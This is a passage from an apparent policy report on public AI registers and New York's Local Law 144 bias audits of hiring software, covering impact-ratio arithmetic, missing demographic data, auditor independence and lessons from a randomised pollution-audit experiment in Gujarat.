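Cases in which someone read an entry and got a system changed are much harder to find. The US Department of Homeland Security retired four AI uses in July 2026, including Hurricane Score, which staff had used in reviewing individual cases. The change became public through an update to the department's inventory, but Das and colleagues do not link the decision to anyone reading the earlier entries. New York's mayor ended the first Digidog trial in April 2021 after a public backlash. The police had filed the robot under a policy on cameras, so that policy probably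 did not alert people to it.

A register may also deter an agency from adopting a system it would be embarrassed to list, but that effect would leave no trace. The clearest documented effect is that the policies published under the POST Act led to changes in that law. Those policies had a reader with staff, a legal duty to review them every year and some access to police records. A register read only by the general public has no such reader. The office that runs a register could collect better evidence of its effects by logging the questions it receives about each entry and any changes that follow.

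### Finding what is missing

An oversight body can look for omissions by comparing the register with records that agencies made for other purposes, though each source misses different systems.

| Compare the register with | What this can find | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, invoices and vendors' customer lists | Systems the government paid for | Free tools and those built in-house |
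| Earlier editions of the register | Systems that vanished without explanation | Systems nobody ever listed |
| Disclosures under other laws, such as surveillance policies or privacy notices | Systems an agency has already admitted to using | Systems that no other law covers |
| Interviews at agencies that reported nothing | Features switched on in ordinary software, and models in spreadsheets | Systems that staff conceal or don't recognise |

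Procurement records are the obvious place to begin, but in New York they would miss many systems that the city did not buy. The child welfare model has no vendor, Google provides its translation service free, and Microsoft lent the technology office trial licences for Copilot.

New York could already check the list of tools its police report under Local Law 35 against the policies they publish. The list includes only facial recognition, a crime-pattern tool and a gunshot detector, but the police also have a published policy on number-plate readers. The technology office's guide to the reporting form uses a plate-reading system as an example of a "ranking" tool. The police may have concluded that their readers do not assist decisions in the sense the law intends. If so, they should be able to explain why in a sentence, which the register could publish.

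A comparison can also give a rough estimate of how much is missing. Suppose a search of purchase records finds 40 tools that meet the definition, and 20 of them are on the register. If purchased tools are registered at the same rate as others, the register contains about half of all tools in use, so a list of 86 implies a total of about 172. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low if large, well-known systems are both easier to find in purchase records and more likely to be registered. Even so, it is more informative than a compliance rate of 100%, and repeating it every year would show whether a rise like the one from 55 tools to 86 came partly from registering older tools that had been missed.

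## Deciding what an audit must measure

New York's yearly list of agency tools has no field for error rates by race. Local Law 144 requires roughly similar figures from private employers whose hiring software it covers. The law's bias audit is mostly arithmetic, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) chose the formula. That choice determines which kinds of discrimination an audit can reveal.

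### From applicants to an impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how impact ratios are calculated. The selection rate is the share of a group that advances, which is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives impact ratios of 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

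For tools that score applicants instead of advancing or rejecting them, the auditor compares scoring rates in the same way. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who scored above the median of the whole sample.

The auditor repeats the calculation for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race, which makes 23 ratios for one tool. The auditor must also state how many people of unknown sex or race the tool assessed.

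Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and readers usually compare the results with the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests. Under that rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced.

The four-fifths rule helps regulators with few staff decide where to look, but it is not the legal test for discrimination. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that US courts treat a ratio below 0.8 as neither necessary nor sufficient to show discrimination, and give more weight to statistical significance. In the example, a gap of at least ten people would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the software treated men and women alike.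 With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and the same two selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would produce a difference in rates that large less than once in 100,000 times.

Watkins and colleagues also point out that counting rejections gives a different ratio from counting selections. If 99% of men and 90% of women advance, the women's impact ratio is a comfortable 0.91, but the software rejects women ten times as often as men.

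Small groups cause the opposite problem, because one person can change their ratio a lot. In the department's worked example of a résumé screener, with 2,571 applicants, only one group's ratio falls below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, which gave them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

Partly for this reason, the rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group making up less than 2% of the data, which would remove the only low ratio in the department's example. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that the excluded groups are often the most vulnerable to bias. Both concerns are reasonable. Seventeen people are too few to support a conclusion about one tool, but if every audit left such groups out entirely, nobody would have enough evidence. The rule does require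 the auditor to justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a researcher could add up the counts from many audits.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, searched for audits published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. They found 44 reports posted by 31 employers and vendors. Because one report can cover several tools or jobs, they counted the results for one tool and one position as a single audit, for a total of 116.

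At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Each audit has many chances to produce a low ratio, so this does not mean that half of the tools discriminated. Of the 23 ratios in an audit, at least three equal 1 by definition, which leaves at most 20 that could be low. If each of those 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The 4% roughly matches an earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, which found that 96% of 386 ratios exceeded 0.8. Real ratios aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that half of audits can have a low ratio even when nearly all ratios are high.

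All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the cases where a set of results included a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which the definition rules out because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue's assessment software at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI combined data in a way that sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest selection rate. One other audit apparently used the highest rate among groups above the 2% limit as the denominator, but also reported ratios for smaller groups. This is somewhat reasonable, because a group of three people who all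 advanced would otherwise lower every other group's ratio. But readers cannot compare ratios across audits if the auditors used different denominators.

The data behind the ratios also varied. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool had assessed. Another 16% used test data, which the rule defines as anything else, and the researchers could not identify the type in the remaining 9%. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with a large enough sample the impact ratios will all be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

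Historical data can also hide a disparity, because an auditor may pool records from several employers. Suppose a large employer has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants and advances half of each group. A small employer uses the same tool with a stricter cut-off and advances 100 of 200 men but only 50 of 200 women, so its own impact ratio for women is 0.5. In the pooled data, 2,550 of 5,200 women and 2,600 of 5,200 men advance, which gives a ratio of 0.98, and the small employer may post that figure.

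Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit it posted. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, mostly HireVue customers. Pooled data could explain this, but the reason was not clear from the reports.

### Broken rules and permitted weaknesses

An inspector could act against some of these faults under current law, but the department would have to change its rule to prevent the others.

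| Fault | How common | Position under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | Conflicts with the rule's definition |
| No date of first use | 86% of audits | An employer must publish the date |
| Selection rate that doesn't match the counts beside it | Several audits | Conflicts with the required calculation, unless rounding explains it |
| Applicants of unknown sex or race | 83% of audits | Permitted if the summary gives their number |
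| Test data | 16% of reports | Permitted if historical data are insufficient, with no standard for quality |
| Data from other employers and other kinds of job | Often impossible to tell | Permitted if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool |
| No mention of the job concerned | 62% of audits | Permitted |

Even the figure for missing dates overstates the number of violations, because some of the 31 organisations were vendors that posted audits of their own products, and employers, not vendors, must publish the date.

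Renewals are also hard to judge. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have broken the yearly requirement, stopped using or selling the tool, or posted a new audit that the researchers didn't find. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, which the law allows.

The permitted weaknesses are partly deliberate. DCWP explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions, that it set no requirements for test data "to allow for flexibility" while good practice develops. It also let auditors decide when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. These choices were defensible in 2023, when hardly anyone had carried out such an audit. Once an auditor had published results from a random number function,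 the department had a good reason to set a minimum standard.

The rule also does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes. The paper adds that different ways of building test data can produce very different results. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same employer, comply with the law and report different ratios.

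### Putting bounds on the missing applicants

Many applicants decline to state their sex or race. The required calculation leaves them out, and in several audits they outnumbered the applicants whose details were known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change a published ratio.

Let *n* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of them that the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Now suppose that all *x* unknown applicants belong to this group. The group then has *n* + *x* members. If the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, it selected *s* members of the group, and if it selected them all, it selected *s* + *x*. The group's true selection rate therefore lies between two limits:

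*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the limits for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, suppose another 50 people applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or about 0.27. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6. The men's rate stays at 0.5, so the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 1.2. The published audit would still report 0.8, with a note that 50 people were of unknown sex. (At the upper limit women would be the most selected group, so a proper audit would give them a ratio of 1 and the men 0.83.)

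When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They then tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would be women. If the software rejected all 25, the women's rate would be 40/125 and their ratio 0.64. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%.

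The 70% is a worst case because it requires every missing applicant to belong to the group the researchers are examining, and the tool to have rejected them all. This can't be true of every group at once, since the same 50 people can't all be women for one ratio and all men for the other. Missing applicants affect the ratios of small groups most. If a tool assessed four Native Hawaiian applicants and 250 people of unknown race, the Native Hawaiian ratio could take almost any value.

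The 28% figure is probably closer to the truth, but the researchers doubted its assumption too, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools really have a ratio below 0.8, and both include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published. The bounds do show that a good ratio means little when it leaves out many applicants.

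Employers could easily narrow the bounds by reporting how many of the applicants of unknown sex advanced. They already know this number, but the rule doesn't require them to publish it. Suppose 20 of the 50 advanced. The women's rate is lowest if only the 30 rejected applicants were women (40/130) and highest if only the 20 successful ones were (60/120). With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's ratio now lies between 0.62 and 1, instead of between 0.53 and 1.2.

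DCWP forbids auditors to fill the gaps by guessing an applicant's race or sex from a name or other data. The ban has some justification, because guesses can be wrong in ways that differ by group. But the department also lets employers without enough demographic data use test data. An employer that never asks applicants about race may therefore be able to post an audit based on invented applicants, while an employer that asks has to publish results for its real applicants.

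### The employer's own cut-off

For tools that give scores, the formula measures who lands in the top half, but few employers select half their applicants. A company that interviews 20 of 200 applicants is choosing the top tenth, and a tool can place equal shares of each group in the top half but very unequal shares near the top.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two groups that have the same average score but a different spread. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves centered on 50, with a standard deviation of 8 in one group and 12 in the other. Half of each group scores above 50, so both impact ratios are 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 66, about 2.3% of the first group and 9.1% of the second get through, and the ratio is 0.25.

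The researchers then looked at a recruitment company that had built ten scoring models and rejected anyone who scored below 50 out of 100. Using data on 77,460 candidates, they checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, to see whether the median score and the company's real cut-off gave the same result under the four-fifths rule. The results differed in four of the 20 comparisons. In one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median, which passes, and 0.75 at the real cut-off, which fails.

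The median and the real cut-off produced the same result in the other 16 comparisons, so the median has some use. One of the four disagreements was tiny (0.80 against 0.79), and in another, the median showed a problem that the real cut-off did not. However, this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, and an employer that takes only the top few per cent could see larger differences. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits and would get more work if audits required more elaborate measurements, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

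They proposed instead that an auditor either average the impact ratio over every possible cut-off or report the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In the model just mentioned, the ratio for Black candidates reached 0.8 at only 33% of the cut-offs. But if the employer has a fixed cut-off, Filippi and colleagues recommend using that. For most employers, this would be simpler and more informative than using the median.

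### Questions that no impact ratio can answer

An impact ratio does not show whether a tool is good at choosing employees. Software that picked applicants by lottery would be useless, yet its ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample. Psychologists use the term validity for whether a test measures what the job requires. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) treats validity as the central question about any screening device under US civil rights law. Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

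Validity also affects what a low ratio means. As Watkins and colleagues explain, an employer in a discrimination case can defend a practice that disadvantages a group if it shows that the practice serves a business need. A lifting test for warehouse staff with a ratio of 0.6 for women might be lawful if the job involves such lifting, but a personality quiz with the same ratio would be much harder to defend. A Local Law 144 audit would report 0.6 in both cases.

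The audit also covers only sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding characteristics such as disability, age and pregnancy. Age would fit the present formula quite easily, since an auditor could compare applicants over and under 40. Disability fits it badly because few applicants disclose one and a tool's effects can vary by disability. A video interview tool that misjudges people who stammer, for example, might have no effect on wheelchair users, so a single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide the harm. An auditor would do better to test the tool with people who have particular disabilities.

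Some firms still drew broad conclusions from their audits. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green on a dashboard. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

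### Why a simple number is still worth having

The best defence of the impact ratio is that anyone can calculate it. An auditor needs only counts of applicants and selections, so a small employer can afford the audit and a vendor cannot block it by refusing to reveal its code. And because the rule prescribes the formula, an auditor can't try several measures of fairness and publish the most flattering. Gerchick and colleagues mention the danger of such selective reporting, which other researchers call "discrimination-hacking".

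Their own study supports requiring specific calculations. They could combine 116 audits by 11 auditors in one dataset because the rule required every auditor to report the same quantities. If each auditor had written a general discussion of fairness instead, nobody could have counted how many found a problem. The department also describes its calculations as a minimum, so auditors can add more.

This argument supports a uniform number, but not this exact one. A ratio at the employer's real cut-off is as easy to calculate as one at the median, and bounds for missing data need one extra line of arithmetic. The audits with ratios above 1 also show that the present formula is less uniform in practice than its supporters might assume.

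Uniformity also depends on common categories. New York City's rule defines its categories as those that employers must report on the EEO-1, a federal form about their workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form, and Hsu (2026) reported in December that the commission had voted 2 to 1 to end the data collection. An employer might now argue that the city's rule refers to categories that no longer exist. A court could well read the rule as meaning the categories in force when the city adopted it, but the city could avoid the dispute by listing the categories itself.

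Other governments have already faced this problem. According to *The EEOC Moves to End EEO Reporting*, a law firm's note on the proposal, California and Illinois amended their own reporting laws in advance so they no longer relied on the federal form. Massachusetts had not, and employers there may have nothing to file.

The four-fifths rule is in a similar position. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had reached the White House for review by October. New York's auditors could still calculate impact ratios, because the city's rule contains the formula. But lawmakers who want the 0.8 threshold to have any consequence should write it into the law.

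### A specification checklist

A law that requires an audit should answer the following questions in its text or in a binding rule. The numerical limits are suggestions that a drafter would need to adapt to the size of the employers covered.

1. Whose data? The audit should use the employer's own applicants from the past 12 months, with separate results for each type of job. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* recommends the same period and suggests limiting the data to hiring relevant to New York. If an employer has too few applicants, the auditor may add pooled data but should show the employer's own figures beside them and state what share of the pool they represent. Test data should be a last resort for new tools. They should consist of realistic applications that the tool itself has scored, and the permission to use them should expire after a year.

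2. Which version? The report should give the tool's name and version number, the date the employer began using it and the dates the data cover. A major change to the model should require a new audit, even if the old one is less than a year old. Earlier reports should stay online at their original addresses, because Gerchick and colleagues noticed new audits replacing old ones at the same address.

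3. Which groups, and compared with whom? The law should list the categories and name the comparison group, such as the most selected group that makes up at least 2% of the applicants. Smaller groups should still appear with their counts, so that others can add them up over several years.

4. Which threshold? The auditor should calculate the impact ratio at the cut-off the employer really uses. If recruiters work down a ranked list instead, the auditor can report the ratio for the top 10%, 25% and 50%. The report should also include a significance test, so that readers can distinguish a gap among 20 people from the same gap among 2,000.

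5. What remains unknown? The report should state how many applicants did not give their sex or race, how many of them advanced, and the lowest and highest ratios that these people could produce. If more than, say, a third of applicants are missing, the report should describe the result as inconclusive, and neither the employer nor the vendor should be allowed to advertise it as a pass.

6. Does the tool measure anything relevant to the job? The employer should publish a short explanation of what the score predicts and the evidence for it. Without this, an employer could improve its ratios by making the tool more random.

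7. What follows a bad result? A fixed pass mark would punish employers for chance results in small groups, and the absence of any consequence makes the audit easy to ignore. A ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant could instead start a timetable. The employer would have 30 days to send the oversight body an explanation and 90 days to show either that the tool is valid for the job and no less discriminatory alternative would work as well, or that it has changed the tool. A second audit would follow six months later. An employer that missed these deadlines would have to stop using the tool until it complied.

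## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

Even when a law specifies every calculation in an audit, the results can be unreliable because the auditor may have reasons to please the company that hired it. Local Law 144 leaves such companies with a good deal of influence.

### How an employer can influence its auditor

An employer that needs a bias audit of its résumé ranker chooses its own auditor. The law does not require auditors to get DCWP's approval, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer can therefore ask several firms how they would treat awkward data and hire the most accommodating one. Firms with a reputation for leniency will tend to win more business.

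The employer then pays the fee. If it only wants a document to post, it has little reason to pay for careful checking, and careful auditors may lose work to cheaper ones.

The employer and the software's vendor also control the data. *Auditing Work* quotes an auditor who said that the city's guidance barely mentioned sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". An employer could do this before giving the auditor the data.

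A year later, the employer needs another audit and decides whether to hire the same firm. Almost all the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could match with a 2023 report came from the same auditor as before. The reason may only be that a familiar auditor is cheaper, but research on credit ratings suggests that the prospect of repeat business can affect results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

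An employer has to post only its most recent audit, so it may be able to discard a result it dislikes by commissioning another audit before using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues say that audit laws need to prevent such "opinion shopping."

Auditors can favour their clients without being dishonest. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, who studied the auditors of carbon offsets, attribute the auditors' failures to "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" in the client's favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

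### What the city's rule means by independent

New York's rule defines an independent auditor as one "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* lists three things that disqualify an auditor:

- having helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool;
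- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them.

National Law Review notes that the ban on employment and financial ties applies only "at any point during the bias audit". Someone who left the vendor's accounts department last week could therefore audit its software this week, and an auditor could take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ended.

The rule doesn't treat the audit fee as a disqualifying interest, presumably because nobody would do the work for free. It is less clear whether other paid work for the employer counts as a "material indirect" financial interest. A firm that earns $10,000 from auditing an employer and $100,000 from advising it has a strong reason to avoid upsetting the client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on company accounts, is stricter, because it forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies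 they audit.

Bias auditors also sell other services. DCI Consulting's *Bias Audits of Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a marketing page, offers to design the analysis and to help employers work out which laws apply to their hiring tests. An auditor that gives this advice loses an audit if it tells the client that the law doesn't apply, and may annoy the client if it says the law does, so its commercial interests could bias the advice either way.

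A vendor can also hire an independent auditor for its own product. Its customers may post the same pooled results, so one vendor's choice of auditor can determine what many employers publish.

Some employers ignored even the plain parts of the definition of an independent auditor. *Auditing Work* reports that some early audits were done in-house, on the theory that another department of the same company was independent. DCWP's published answers exclude anyone who works for the employer. But since auditors don't need approval, DCWP would discover the problem only if it read the audit and asked who wrote it.

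### What the auditors reported

*Auditing Work* is the main study of how this arrangement worked in practice. The researchers conducted its 16 interviews between July and December 2023, the first six months of enforcement. They sent 42 invitations to people they found through published audits, their own contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. A sample like this is good for finding out what kinds of problems auditors met, but it can't show how common each one was.

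Getting data was one of auditors' worst problems. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor said getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles for clients and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting data they needed. Some clients released only a little data at first and gave full access once early results suggested a problem.

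Some clients also resisted the findings. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, beginning with a client's insistence that it must have sent the wrong data. Other clients did not record sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split between men and women because the US population is about half and half. Auditors also said that guessing applicants' race or sex from their names persisted, although the city forbids it.

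The people interviewed did not agree on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the tool, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. A few did more than one of these. One organisation followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, and draft criteria written by another participant in the study. Others relied on their experience in statistics, software or psychology.

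They disagreed most about giving advice. Two argued that an auditor should assess a system once and offer no help with improving it, so both declined to call themselves auditors. Another said that working closely with clients on their record-keeping made a better audit possible. An auditor can't do much with chaotic records, but one who has spent months organising a client's data may be reluctant to report bad results. A law could let one firm help with the records and another do the audit.

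*Auditing Work* also argues that auditors face legal risk, though this argument doesn't come from its interviews. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computer systems a crime. An auditor who collected data from a hiring platform without permission might break that law or the platform's terms of service, and it is hard to tell in advance which methods are safe. Auditors therefore have good reason to use only the data the company provides. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who test systems properly. Auditors face less risk from doing bad work, since Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers alone.

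The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They blamed its narrow definition of covered tools, its reliance on publicity, problems with data and the unsettled role of the auditor. They found only 19 published audits, five of them from vendors.

The interviews are strong evidence of problems with data and with the auditor's role, which auditors see at first hand, but weaker evidence about applicants and employers, whom the study did not focus on. Several participants also said the law gave companies a reason to adopt better practices, and one said the audits had left each client with a single document describing its AI system. Another considered the law a flawed but necessary first attempt.

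### A small market

Only 11 auditors produced the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each accounted for 20% of the reports and BABL AI for another 16%, so three firms wrote more than half. The other eight averaged about two reports each. These figures cover only published audits that the researchers could find, and the shares could change if they included the work of firms that mostly do unpublished audits.

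Concentration in the audit market might help, because a well-known auditor has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues make this point, but add that recent US experience, including with credit rating agencies, suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reporting reliable without oversight. A small market also makes each large client more important to its auditor. If a vendor with many customers sends all of them to one auditor, the auditor can't easily afford to lose that vendor.

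Gerchick and colleagues found no published report of a failed tool from the auditor that had declared tools "passed" despite missing data. The auditor may have been too lenient, or employers whose tools failed may have stopped using them, in which case they had no duty to publish the audits.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire auditors. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

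This system had safeguards that Local Law 144 lacks. Each audit team had to meet technical standards and renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Given the low fees, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

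With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to two groups. The old system continued at 240 plants, while the other 233 spent two years, 2009 and 2010, under a new system that changed four things.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
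3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking too good.

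Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants met the standard, but the auditors reported a rate 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced this false compliance by 23 points, or about 80%, but did not end it. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

The same audit firms reported more honestly when they had different incentives, so the new system did not work by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the difference was at least as large as in the full sample.

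About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. For one common measure of water pollution, it was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water got no further treatment.) Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

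The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, which they thought were genuine, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator acted against them more often. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70% of those over ten times the limit.

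### Which change made the difference

The design can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat readings, because every plant under the new system got all three at once. There were too few plants to test each change on its own.

The bonus began a year later, and there is some separate evidence of its effect. Just as it started, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. The plants' real emissions had been falling, so the jump suggests that auditors had become more truthful. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so some other change at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

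The evidence about the repeat readings is weaker. After a college checked one of an auditor's plants under the old system, the auditor's reports on other plants under that system became more accurate, perhaps because the auditor realised that any plant could be checked.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their results. Without checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the readings. A randomly assigned auditor can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost. This reasoning is plausible and consistent with research on hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher pay reduced corruption in purchasing only when audits were reasonably likely. A government that copies only one part of the package can't expect the full 80%.

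The whole package also looked affordable. The researchers put its cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. The regulator approved random assignment, a preset fee and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study.

### From factories to hiring software

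Each kind of influence that a New York employer has over its auditor has a counterpart in the Gujarat system.

| Employer's influence | Change in Gujarat | Possible version for bias audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The oversight body draws a name from a pool, leaving out firms that have advised the employer or vendor |
| Pays the fee | Flat fee from a central fund | Employers pay a set charge to the oversight body, which pays the auditor |
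| Supplies the data | Unannounced repeat readings | A second auditor takes a fresh copy of the records from the vendor's system and repeats the calculation |
| Decides on renewal | Auditors get their plants by lottery each year | Accurate auditors get more assignments, whatever results they report |

The repeat reading is the hardest part to copy. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same substance with the same equipment. The arithmetic of a bias audit is even easier to repeat, since two auditors with the same records and formula should get the same impact ratio. But the choices that matter most come before the arithmetic, such as which months to cover and whether to use pooled or test data. New York's rules leave these choices so open that a check could not show that an auditor had chosen wrongly. A city therefore has to specify the data before it can judge the auditors.

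Beyond a narrow calculation like the impact ratio, there is no agreed measure of whether software is biased, and there is none for whether a powerful AI model is safe. Without an agreed measure, a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for agreeing with whoever did the second check, and they would learn to copy that person's methods, including the mistakes. In such cases, it might be better to pay auditors a flat fee and have a panel review their reasoning.

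The Gujarat regulator could also punish polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. Local Law 144 attaches no consequence to a bad ratio, so more honest audits in New York might change what applicants can read without changing how employers hire. But New York employers also have less to fear from a bad result than those factories did, so they may put less pressure on their auditors. The studies of Local Law 144 that counted published results used posted summaries, which can't show how often auditors make results look better than they are.

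Better auditors don't bring in companies that avoid audits altogether. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. Some of these plants claimed to be exempt, as many New York employers do.

An auditor may need weeks to understand a complicated hiring system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive.

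### Accreditation, rotation and inspection

Accreditation means that auditors need a licence. *Auditing Work* recommends standards for who may audit, and a licence would probably stop some of the crudest work, such as audits based on random numbers. But a licence does little to stop auditors who know the right answer from reporting another one. This happened in Gujarat even though all the auditors there had certificates.

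Carbon offsets raise a similar concern. Companies buy them to make up for their own emissions, and approved auditors check the projects that generate them. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by Coglianese and Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. All were listed on Verra, the largest register, and 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of them. Verra replied that its system is rigorous and that the research behind the criticism seemed to have "worked backward from a predetermined conclusion", as quoted in *Caveat emptor*, a reddmonitor blog post critical of offsets.

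The 64% figure shows that approval failed to keep bad projects out, but it doesn't show that most auditors are careless. If one project in 100 were bad, an auditor that had validated 100 projects would have a 63% chance of having approved at least one bad one. A licence is probably most useful because a regulator can revoke it, but the regulator needs evidence of bad work to do so.

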